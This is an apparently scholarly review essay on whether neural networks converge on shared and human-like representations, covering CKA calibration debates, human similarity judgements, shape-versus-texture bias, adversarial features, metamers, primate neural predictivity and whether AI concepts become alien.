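*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argued that larger networks can seem to agree more for purely statistical reasons. Some measures of agreement are global, meaning that they compare two complete tables of similarities, including those between things that are not alike. The most common global measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), gives a positive score even for unrelated representations, and this score rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

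To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to different images many times and recalculated the best match each time. They then found a threshold that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time and converted the original score into a calibrated one:

calibrated score = (original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

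Before calibration, the CKA between vision networks and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the one for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on a common overall arrangement or the exact distances between things. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

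In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the calibration itself could have removed the global trend. The threshold depends mostly on whichever pair of layers agrees most by chance, even if the real match is between other layers. For example, a small language model might have a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model might have a best score of 0.40 but a threshold of 0.30, because one of its layers is especially prone to chance agreement. Its calibrated score would be 0.14, lower than the small model's even though its best score is higher.

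Shi's team tested this on four families of language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with model size in all four. Calibrating the best match changed the correlation with size from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When the team instead calibrated scores for a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the model, the direction of the trend stayed the same in every family.

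This reply weakens the argument against global convergence but doesn't show that global convergence happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depended on how the researchers scaled the representations. With a simpler scaling method, both CKA and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ fell as model size increased, instead of rising. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

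### How detailed the agreement is

The number of photographs also affects neighbour overlap. In the four-photograph example, the networks agree about the brown chair only because the set contains no other furniture. If someone adds a white stool, the network that goes by kind will pair the chair with the stool, while the one that goes by colour will still pair it with the boxer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a similar effect in the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.135 for the original 1,024 pairs of images and captions, but 0.008 when the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million.

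When the comparison always used the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision networks and language models therefore seem to form similar broad groups but differ in the details within them. Vague captions explain only part of this difference. Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, but agreement with the vision networks stopped improving once the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words.

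Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data, either images or text, agreed much more closely, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 even in the larger collections. Shi's team, using collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs, found that overlap between vision networks also fell as the collection grew, though more slowly than overlap between vision and language networks. The median rate of decline implies that overlap between vision networks falls by more than half over that range. Vision networks therefore share a good deal of fine detail, but far from all of it.

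In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure. For each network, they found the shortest set of links connecting all the items, and then counted the links that different networks shared. This number rose with model capability even after calibration, but the trend faded when they also required the links to have similar lengths. The rise in shared links would suggest that networks agree on some global structure. But Shi's team found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local result.

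These distinctions matter because networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on categories. Squaring the similarities between the boxer, poodle, cat and chair kept their order but changed the best grouping. Similarly, Shi's team proved that in a simplified model, two standard training methods produce distances that differ in value but all fall in the same order.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose that networks learn roughly the same facts about which objects have which attributes, such as being furry or having wheels, but weight the attributes differently. Objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in every network, but the distances vary. As evidence, they broke representations down into features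 of which only a few are active for any one item, and these features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original representations did. This explanation resembles Rosch's account of attributes that occur together, and it raises the same question of where the list of attributes comes from.

### What agreement cannot show

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show what they have in common. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in poor light, it is unclear why it should mean "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light". Similarly, two networks might respond alike to every photograph of a dog because both detect dogs or because both detect fur at a certain scale, and their neighbour overlap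 would be the same either way. Landau and Keren recommend examining how the rest of the network uses a representation, which could help distinguish these cases.

Agreement between vision networks and language models is also weak evidence that the world forces particular categories, because language models learn human concepts from text people wrote. If a vision network forms the same broad groups, this shows only that those groups are visible in photographs.

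Agreement among vision networks has a similar weakness. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models are suited to tasks people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects. People's choices of photographs and tasks could therefore give networks of any architecture a "food" dimension, and comparing more networks of the same kind would not help rule this out.

The comparison of Taskonomy encoders comes closest to testing networks trained on less human-centred tasks. The encoder trained to remove noise from photographs gets the same scenes as the one trained to classify objects, but its task depends much less on telling chairs from tables. The denoising encoder's dimensions were the least universal in the group.

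## Comparisons of networks with human similarity judgements

Even if networks agree with one another, their similarity judgements may differ from people's. Researchers often test this by giving both the same odd-one-out questions.

Things can be similar in appearance or in meaning. An orange looks like a basketball, but it is closer in meaning to a banana because people eat both. A photograph shows the colours, shapes and textures that make things look alike. Similarity in meaning depends on what things are and what people do with them, which a photograph shows only indirectly, through signs such as an animal's eyes and fur.

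### The THINGS images and choices

The THINGS database contains 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, according to *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023). In *THINGS-data*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made online about these objects. Participants saw one photograph of each object.

There are just over a billion ways to pick three of the 1,854 objects, and people judged fewer than one in 200 of them. But each pair of objects came up about eight times on average, usually with a different third object, which provides the context. A dog goes with a cat when the third object is a chair, but perhaps not when it is a wolf. Averaging over many contexts partly answers Goodman's objection that similarity depends on context, although the list of objects still determines which contexts are included.

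Researchers fill in the missing judgements by fitting a short list of dimensions to the choices. As in the comparison of 162 networks, every object has a score on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects, *S*, is the sum of the products of their scores. The probability that someone keeps objects *a* and *b* together and rejects *c* is

e^*S*(*a*,*b*) / (e^*S*(*a*,*b*) + e^*S*(*a*,*c*) + e^*S*(*b*,*c*))

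Suppose there are only two dimensions, one for animals and one for brown things. A boxer dog scores 2 and 1 on them, a white cat 1.5 and 0, and a brown chair 0 and 1. The similarity is 3 for the boxer and the cat, 1 for the boxer and the chair, and 0 for the cat and the chair. The formula predicts that 84% of people will reject the chair, 11% the cat and 4% the boxer.

The fitting program starts by giving each object random scores on 150 dimensions, then adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices people made. It also pushes scores towards zero, so that each object has only a few high ones, and drops dimensions on which hardly any objects score high.

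### Human and network dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied this method to people and to VGG-16, a 2014 network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 labelled classes. For each of 20 million triples drawn from 24,102 THINGS photographs, they calculated which two photographs VGG-16 represented as most alike and treated the third as the network's choice of odd one out. The program found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

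Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly about appearance, mainly about meaning, or a mixture, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning. The network also had some dimensions about meaning, such as "food-related" and "fire-related", but more of its dimensions were about appearance, such as "round" and "green", or were mixed. Four other networks showed the same pattern. It was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions as well as images.

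The instruction to focus on the object probably doesn't explain this difference, even though the network processed the whole picture. According to the study's 2024 preprint, when the researchers asked a new group to consider the whole image, their choices matched those of an object-focused group about as well as choices within that group matched each other. Another possible cause is the number of photographs. The network's choices covered 13 photographs of each object, whereas people saw only one, so only the network's dimensions could reflect differences between pictures of the same object.

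The researchers also altered photographs to check whether the network's dimensions represented what they seemed to. They changed a toilet from white to black, made a set of bottles more curved, and replaced the background behind a manhole. The scores mostly rose or fell on the dimensions that appeared to represent the altered property. Pictures that a program generated to score as highly as possible on a dimension also fitted the names people had given that dimension.

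A direct comparison with the human dimensions was less reassuring. The closest pairs of human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but the network's "animal" dimension gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to some cages and pieces of mesh. Its "string" dimension included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Looking only at the highest-scoring pictures would not have revealed these mismatches, which are real examples of Landau and Keren's "dog, or horse in poor light" problem.

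Mahner and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.55 between the human and network similarity structures. They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons, so their agreement on the task makes their similarity structures look more alike than they are.

### Which networks agree with people

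Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared many more networks with human choices about the THINGS images, in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. They found that a network's size and architecture made almost no difference to how often it agreed with people. Its accuracy on ImageNet correlated only weakly with agreement (0.10). The training images and the training task mattered much more. Among self-supervised networks, those trained to solve jigsaws or detect how far a picture had been rotated agreed with people least.

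The researchers also adjusted each representation with a *linear transformation*, which can stretch, shrink and mix the representation's directions but cannot add information. They fitted it to some of the human choices and tested it on pictures of other objects. The adjustment raised agreement considerably. Networks trained with captions, and one trained on a huge labelled collection, reached 60 to 61.5%. Guessing would score 33%, and no method could do better than about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

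Agreement also depended on what linked the two objects that people kept together. Networks generally did well when the link was food or animals, but poorly when it was sport or royalty. A tennis ball and a tennis net look nothing alike, and they belong together only because people invented a game that uses both. After the adjustment, the networks trained on captions or the huge labelled collection did much better on sport than the others. They may have learned this link from what people wrote about the pictures.

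The result about size did not hold in a different kind of test. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people work out which of two dinosaurs would like the object in each photograph. The hidden rule might be that one dinosaur liked metallic things and the other did not. Larger networks tended to predict people's choices better, but size, training data and training method varied together, so size may not have been the cause.

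### Broad and narrow categories

Similarity can also depend on how broad the categories are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They collected a new dataset, called Levels, in which 473 people picked the odd one out from triples of ImageNet photographs. Triples showing three different kinds of thing tested broad similarities, triples showing only one kind tested fine similarities, and triples with two pictures of one kind and one of another tested category boundaries.

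The networks agreed with the majority of people on 70 to 94% of the boundary triples, but on only 41 to 63% of the fine triples and 35 to 57% of the broad ones. ViT-B, a network trained on ImageNet labels, was one of the worst on broad triples, doing little better than chance. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, which had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

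This failure is understandable, because training a network to separate 1,000 classes does little to make it represent lizards as more similar to dogs than to plants. It is also consistent with the results of the search for categories in CIFAR-100, where a program that relied on visual similarity recovered the narrow human classes much better than the broad ones.

Learning from text seems to help with broad similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that processes both images and text. It matched the majority choice of human participants on 61% of the broad triples, about as often as one participant matched the majority of the others.

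### Adding human structure to networks

The researchers then developed AligNet, a method for giving networks a more human similarity structure. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices. This raised its agreement with people on those images from 44% to 62%.

The adjusted network served as a teacher for other networks. The researchers used its representations to group ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They then made ten million new triples, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how likely people were to reject each photograph. They trained the other networks, called students, to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values to preserve what they had already learned.

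The table shows how often three students agreed with the majority of people on Levels before and after this training. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Network and original training | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled images | 36% → 68% | 46% → 60% | 89% → 94% |
| DINOv2, images only | 57% → 69% | 58% → 62% | 90% → 93% |
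| SigLIP, images and captions | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| Agreement among people | 62% | 66% | 89% |

The students could score higher than a typical person because the test rewards the most common answer, and each person sometimes gives an unusual one.

Some of the improvement came from copying a larger network rather than from human judgements. In the 2024 preprint of the AligNet study, copying SigLIP without the adjustment to human choices raised ViT-B's agreement on broad triples from 36% to 56%, so human judgements account for only the last 12 points of its improvement. The same procedure lowered DINOv2's agreement from 57% to 49%, so its improvement did depend on human judgements.

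The preprint also tested a linear transformation without retraining the network. This raised DINOv2's agreement on broad triples from 57% to 66%, nearly as high as the full method did. So DINOv2 had extracted much of the information needed for broad human categories from images alone, but weighted it differently than people do. ViT-B improved only from 36% to 41%, so reweighting is not always enough.

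### What better generalisation shows

AligNet made networks better at other tasks. The researchers tested four networks on ten image collections, giving each network one labelled example of each class. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. The networks also did better when they learned a class from some of its subclasses and had to recognise its other subclasses, and on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

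One explanation is that the human similarity structure makes learning more efficient. Animals share many properties that a photograph does not show clearly, so a learner that represents lizards as similar to other animals can learn more from a single example. If so, other efficient learners may develop the same structure for the same reason, which would support the view that broad categories are forced.

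However, the tests used human categories. If people group lizards with dogs as "animals", a network trained to agree with people will do better at recognising "animals". That improvement would show only that human categories help a learner reproduce human categories. Demircan's dinosaur task is a clear case, because the researchers took its rules from the dimensions of human similarity judgements. Two of the three methods they tested for making networks more human-like improved accuracy on average, but none consistently improved predictions of people's choices.

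Some of the AligNet results are harder to explain this way. ViT-B improved at recognising types of flower and land use from single examples. Grouping flowers together as people do should not by itself help a network tell one type of flower from another. But the teacher had been trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, and may have passed on some of what it had learned about flowers.

A better test would use classes that people did not choose, such as the labellings found in *Task Discovery*. If networks with human-like similarities also learned those classes from fewer examples than other networks, the human similarity structure would seem to be useful for more than human tasks. If they needed more examples, it would seem to suit human tasks at the expense of others.

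AligNet also made networks more like other networks. Mahner and colleagues compared nine AligNet models with their original versions and found that average universality, which measures similarity to a large set of other networks, rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Because the comparison was with other networks, the AligNet models did not score higher merely because they had all copied the same teacher. This would be expected if human judgements and network training both reflect the same structure in the world. But many of the other networks had learned from human labels or captions, which could also explain the resemblance.

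It is also unclear how widely people share the structure that AligNet added. The Levels participants all spoke fluent English, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures. The earlier container study suggests that language affects perceived similarity only modestly, but it did not test links such as sport or royalty.

### Why shared dimensions can differ from typical ones

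The comparison of VGG-16 with people found that networks rely heavily on appearance, while the comparison of 162 networks found that the dimensions they share are mostly about meaning. These results are compatible because the first study described all of a network's dimensions and the second identified which ones reappear in other networks. Suppose two networks both have a dimension for animals, but one also has a dimension for brown things and the other has one for lawns. The only dimension they share is about meaning, but half of each network's dimensions are about appearance.

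The studies also differed in how they treated mixed dimensions, which combine a shared concept with a shared appearance. In the comparison with people, the large number of these dimensions was part of the evidence that networks rely more on appearance than people do. In the comparison of 162 networks, they counted towards the 80% of highly universal dimensions that involved meaning. A dimension for green plants could therefore support either conclusion.

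The dimensions a network doesn't share with people influence its similarity structure about as much as the ones it does. A network can therefore have a human-like dimension for animals and still judge similarity differently from people when other dimensions outweigh it.

A person and two networks can all have a dimension for animals and still disagree about which of three images is the odd one out. For example, the images might show a brown dog on a carpet, a white cat on a lawn and a brown chair on a lawn. A person who judges by kind of object picks the chair. A network that gives more weight to brown things than to animals picks the cat, and one that gives more weight to lawns than to animals picks the dog.

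## Networks that classify well using features people do not use

A network can give photographs the same labels people do but rely on different features, for example by recognising an elephant from its skin instead of its outline. There would then be more than one way to recognise an elephant, but "elephant" would still be a human category. A stronger claim is that networks find categories people lack, based on predictive patterns nobody had noticed. There is much more evidence that networks use different features than that they find new categories.

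### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape. To test whether networks do too, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) used a program that repaints one photograph with the surface pattern of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 everyday categories and tested people and four networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

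Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. VGG-16 is also the network whose dimensions were about appearance more often than people's were.

One explanation is that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require much knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a type of network, designed by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, that examines small patches separately and cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, its five best guesses included the correct class for 70% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

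The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network scored only 10% when trained on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape in 81% of the conflicts instead of 22%. ResNet-50 can therefore rely on either shape or texture, and the training pictures strongly affect which it uses.

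### How much of the texture bias remains

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with the original test. The added texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage over the shape. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have led them to choose by shape. And a network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may not depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

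Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. A coarse grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a fine one also breaks up parts such as wheels and eyes. They reduced texture by smoothing the picture and removed colour by converting it to greyscale. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

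| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle leaves most of the texture intact, yet the ResNet-50 with basic training kept little more than a quarter of its accuracy, so it needed more than texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of small parts. A modern training method removed much of the difference between the network and people, and CLIP almost matched people. The test is imperfect because shuffling creates artificial edges, which may confuse networks more than people. The researchers also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence,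 and networks may differ more from people on harder ones.

The most useful features also depend on the kind of image. A ResNet-50 that Burgert's team trained on medical images relied more on colour, while one they trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. The reliance on texture makes sense because a field seen from above has a characteristic surface but no characteristic outline.

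Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often couldn't tell which texture a repainted picture was supposed to show. People's agreement with one another was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team made 6,000 clearer pictures that present shape or texture in a purer form. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures but 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP preferred shape. Tests of pure cues show which cues a network can use, but a network that can use both may still classify by texture when they conflict.

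Many recent networks still differ from people on the original kind of test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks typically choose the shape only 20 to 40% of the time. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks favoured texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied more on shape. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a standard network relied on texture and a retrained one came close to people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that networks that learn to generate images rely much more on shape than traditional ones do.

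Lu and colleagues reduced the bias by imitating how human vision develops. They started training their networks on blurred, faded, low-contrast pictures, like those a newborn sees, and gradually improved the pictures to match the vision of a 25-year-old. On 1.5 million photographs, this raised the share of shape choices from 34% to as much as 90%, but somewhat reduced accuracy. A milder version raised the share to 70% and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, at 65% against 63%. Two networks can therefore name objects about equally well but differ greatly in how much they rely on shape.

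But a higher score doesn't always mean that a network is better at using shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background of the test pictures raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Learning to ignore backgrounds could explain part of the improvement from that training.

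### Patterns too faint to see

Besides texture, which people can see, networks respond to patterns that people can't. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a well-known example in which imperceptible noise made a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns can carry real information about what a picture shows, so responding to them isn't necessarily a malfunction.

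The researchers altered each photograph in CIFAR-10 very slightly, until a trained network assigned it to a particular wrong class, and then labelled the photograph as that class. In one version, the wrong class was always the next one on the list, so all the pictures labelled "cat" looked to people like birds. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

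A learner that relied on what people can see would have called birds cats and got nearly everything wrong. The network got about 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with random wrong labels, it got about 63% right. Only the faint pattern in the training pictures could have helped the network classify correctly, so that pattern must also occur in ordinary photographs of the same class. Networks with other designs could also learn from these pictures.

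Unlike the green pixel rule, the faint patterns help predict a category that people care about, even though people don't use them. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns, because the researchers made every other feature misleading or uninformative.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with *metamers*, a term from colour science for physically different lights that look the same. They recorded a network's response to a photograph at one stage of processing, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same response at that stage. The network gave the new picture the same label as the photograph.

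People could usually recognise what a metamer was meant to show when it matched an early stage of the network, but metamers that matched a late stage often looked like meaningless noise. This happened with self-supervised networks as well as those trained on labels, so human labels were not the cause. Training networks to withstand small, deliberate alterations made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but didn't remove the difference.

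Any viewer that recognises cats has to ignore some differences between pictures, such as where the cat is sitting. But networks often failed to recognise each other's metamers, so the metamers reflect more than what every good classifier must ignore. The metamers that other networks failed to recognise tended to be the ones people failed to recognise too. Many of the things a network ignores are therefore peculiar to that network, which fits the finding that networks have many dimensions they don't share.

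### Accurate networks and the primate brain

Networks that were better at recognising objects used to be better models of the primate brain too. To test a network as a model of the brain, researchers find the weighted combination of its units that best matches the activity of recorded neurons for some pictures, then use it to predict the neurons' activity for other pictures. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) did this for 135 networks, using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to make worse predictions.

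The monkeys had looked at different points in a picture, so the researchers could also tell which parts of it affected the neurons' responses. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces. But in the most accurate networks, the units that best matched those neurons often responded strongly to the background.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, in a larger collection of results, networks predicted the neurons' activity better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, and worse beyond that. At about 70% accuracy, they explained roughly half of the variation in the activity. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on one version of ImageNet, predicted the activity about as well as a network from 2019.

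They found a similar pattern when they compared networks with people. In an online game, players had highlighted the parts of photographs they thought were important for recognising the object. Once networks passed a certain accuracy, the regions they relied on matched the players' choices less well. Some of the most accurate networks relied on backgrounds and even watermarks.

The 2023 experiment was narrow, since each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the recorded neurons were in areas known for responding to faces. But the same trend appeared in three other sets of recordings. It is less clear whether the networks' vision had improved. A watermark may help a network on ImageNet if one class includes many photographs from the same source, but it would be useless for recognizing objects in real surroundings. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning patterns specific to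 ImageNet rather than from better vision.

The decline also complicates the evidence from Yu and colleagues that accurate networks become more alike. If these networks are also becoming less like monkeys, they are not converging on primate vision. But the two findings come from different networks and measures, so they may not describe the same change.

Networks can classify accurately using human-like features, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce them. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify photographs while also giving importance to the regions that people had highlighted. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, and the researchers report that this kind of training doesn't reduce accuracy.

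### Reading sex from the retina

In all these experiments, people could already recognise the categories by sight. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a better test of whether networks can find visual distinctions that people lack. Eye specialists had studied these photographs for decades but knew no way to tell a patient's sex from one. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to do it. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would give the man's the higher score for "male" about 97% of the time.

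Parsa Delavari and colleagues later tried to find out which features such networks were using. They trained a network and examined which parts of the photographs affected its answers. This suggested 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They tested all 14 on a new set of photographs, then retested the nine that passed on another set, where five passed again. In male eyes, for example, the visible blood vessels had a greater total length and more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

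The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than people with no medical background. Afterwards they did much better than chance, though not nearly as well as the best networks. People had lacked this distinction partly because they had no reason to look for it, since doctors can learn a patient's sex without examining the retina.

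However, people supplied the labels "male" and "female", and the network found visible signs of them. The case shows that images can contain useful distinctions that experts have missed, but it does not show that a network would find this distinction without labels.

### Artefacts and real patterns

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether features like those in Ilyas's experiment are real patterns that scientists could study or artefacts of the way networks process images. Successful prediction alone can't answer this question, because artefacts can also be useful for prediction. A lens flare, for example, shows that there is a bright light nearby, even though the flare is not an object in the scene.

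The retinal differences are easier to assess because researchers can measure blood vessels without using the network. They also found the differences in new photographs and taught people to recognize them. This is good evidence that at least some of the differences the network used were real. On Boyd's account of natural kinds, the evidence would be even stronger if someone could explain what causes male and female eyes to differ.

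It is harder to tell whether the faint patterns in Ilyas's photographs are artefacts. They predict the right class in ordinary photographs, and networks of several designs can learn them. But those networks may process images in similar ways and so produce similar artefacts. Nobody can independently measure most of these patterns, whereas blood vessels can be measured. Freiesleben notes that it is not yet known whether people could understand the patterns at all.

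### Why success may not require human concepts

Freiesleben argues against the common assumption that a network must have learned human concepts if it does a human task well. A classifier receives an image *X* and has to predict its label *Y*. If all mistakes count equally, the best possible classifier always chooses the label with the highest probability given the image:

the *y* for which P(*Y* = *y* | *X*) is largest

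The formula specifies the best answer for each image but not how to compute it, so two networks could give the same answer for every image while using entirely different features.

Freiesleben's example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use clues that people use, such as overall shape or shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the training photographs, such as the background. Networks probably use a mixture of these. They must learn more than accidents, because engineers can often adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

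*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) points out that people use concepts to communicate and to handle many different tasks, while a simple classifier can often take a shortcut. This limits the argument, since a network with more tasks may have fewer workable representations, as Huh and colleagues argue.

López-Rubio's *Throwing light on black boxes* argues instead that categories like "chair" are "not arbitrary" but exist in the pictures themselves. Networks trained to recognise or generate scenes, such as kitchens and dining rooms, developed units that responded to chairs, tables and trees, although nobody had labelled those objects. In the networks that generated scenes, researchers could add an object by activating the matching units, and the surroundings changed to suit it. Activating the door units in the middle of the sky often produced no door.

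This is good evidence that such objects can be useful to a network that was never given their names. But a kitchen is a human category too, and chairs are a good way to recognise rooms that people have furnished. Freiesleben also finds the match between units and concepts weak. In one influential study of image classifiers, the area that activated a unit and the area people had marked overlapped by no more than 30%, even in the best examples shown. The researchers counted any overlap above 4% as a match. They also started from a list of human concepts, so they could not have found any that people lack.

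A network may have learned a concept even if no single unit matches it well, because the information may be spread over many units. Freiesleben accepts this and thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. The disagreement with López-Rubio is therefore mostly about how much the human concepts reveal. If networks find "chair" along with many other useful patterns, then "chair" is not arbitrary, nor is it the only good choice.

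### Do concepts become alien beyond human ability?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture that the most human-like concepts appear in networks with roughly human ability. He expects very simple models to be easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones to have confused concepts because they lack the capacity to represent the right ones. As networks approach human performance, their concepts should become clearer and more familiar. Beyond that point, the concepts should stay clear but become increasingly alien and harder for people to understand.

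Olah's evidence for the rising part of this curve was that better image networks seemed easier to interpret. InceptionV1, for example, seemed to have clearer concepts than the older AlexNet. Daniel Filan replied in a review of evhub's post that this evidence was weak, because a network's concepts can look familiar even when nobody understands how the network constructs them. The texture experiments also count against this example, because GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, chose the shape less often than AlexNet did.

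The results from monkeys fit the conjecture better, since the networks became more like primates as they improved, then less like them as they improved further. But people can understand a feature without using it to classify. They know what watermarks are, for example, but don't use them to recognise animals, so a network that relies on watermarks is using a familiar concept in an unusual way.

Other evidence does not show networks moving steadily away from people as they become more capable. CLIP is much more capable than the early networks, yet it was the closest to people when Burgert's team removed shape, texture or colour. In the large comparisons of networks, accuracy on ImageNet also had little connection with human odd-one-out choices or with universality.

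The answer may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about AI with broad, human-level abilities or better, argues that such AI's concepts in physics and mathematics are likely to become alien, because people themselves keep replacing theirs with better ones. Modern physicists describe matter very differently from the ancient Greeks, but the way people think about dogs has not changed like this. The essay therefore predicts that once AI systems can reliably recognise dogs, more advanced ones will have little reason to abandon the features people use.

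Ilyas's experiment suggests one way this could be wrong. If faint patterns provide any information about dogs that their visible shape does not, the best possible classifier would use both. It might agree with people about nearly every dog while relying partly on patterns they cannot see.

People may be able to learn some unfamiliar features, as the ophthalmologists did. Olah studied networks trained on ImageNet and reported, in a comment on evhub's post, learning a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart. These features were new to Olah, but a dog breeder might already have known many of them.

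## Experiments that change a network's data, labels or task

In 2014, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared many computer models with activity in the human inferior temporal cortex. The best match came from a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its rank correlation with the human data was 0.24, against 0.17 for the best model with little or no training on labels. But that network also had eight layers and had seen far more photographs than the models that trained on 884. Labels, depth or the number of photographs could each explain the result, so the comparison doesn't establish that a network needs human labels to sort objects as a primate brain does.

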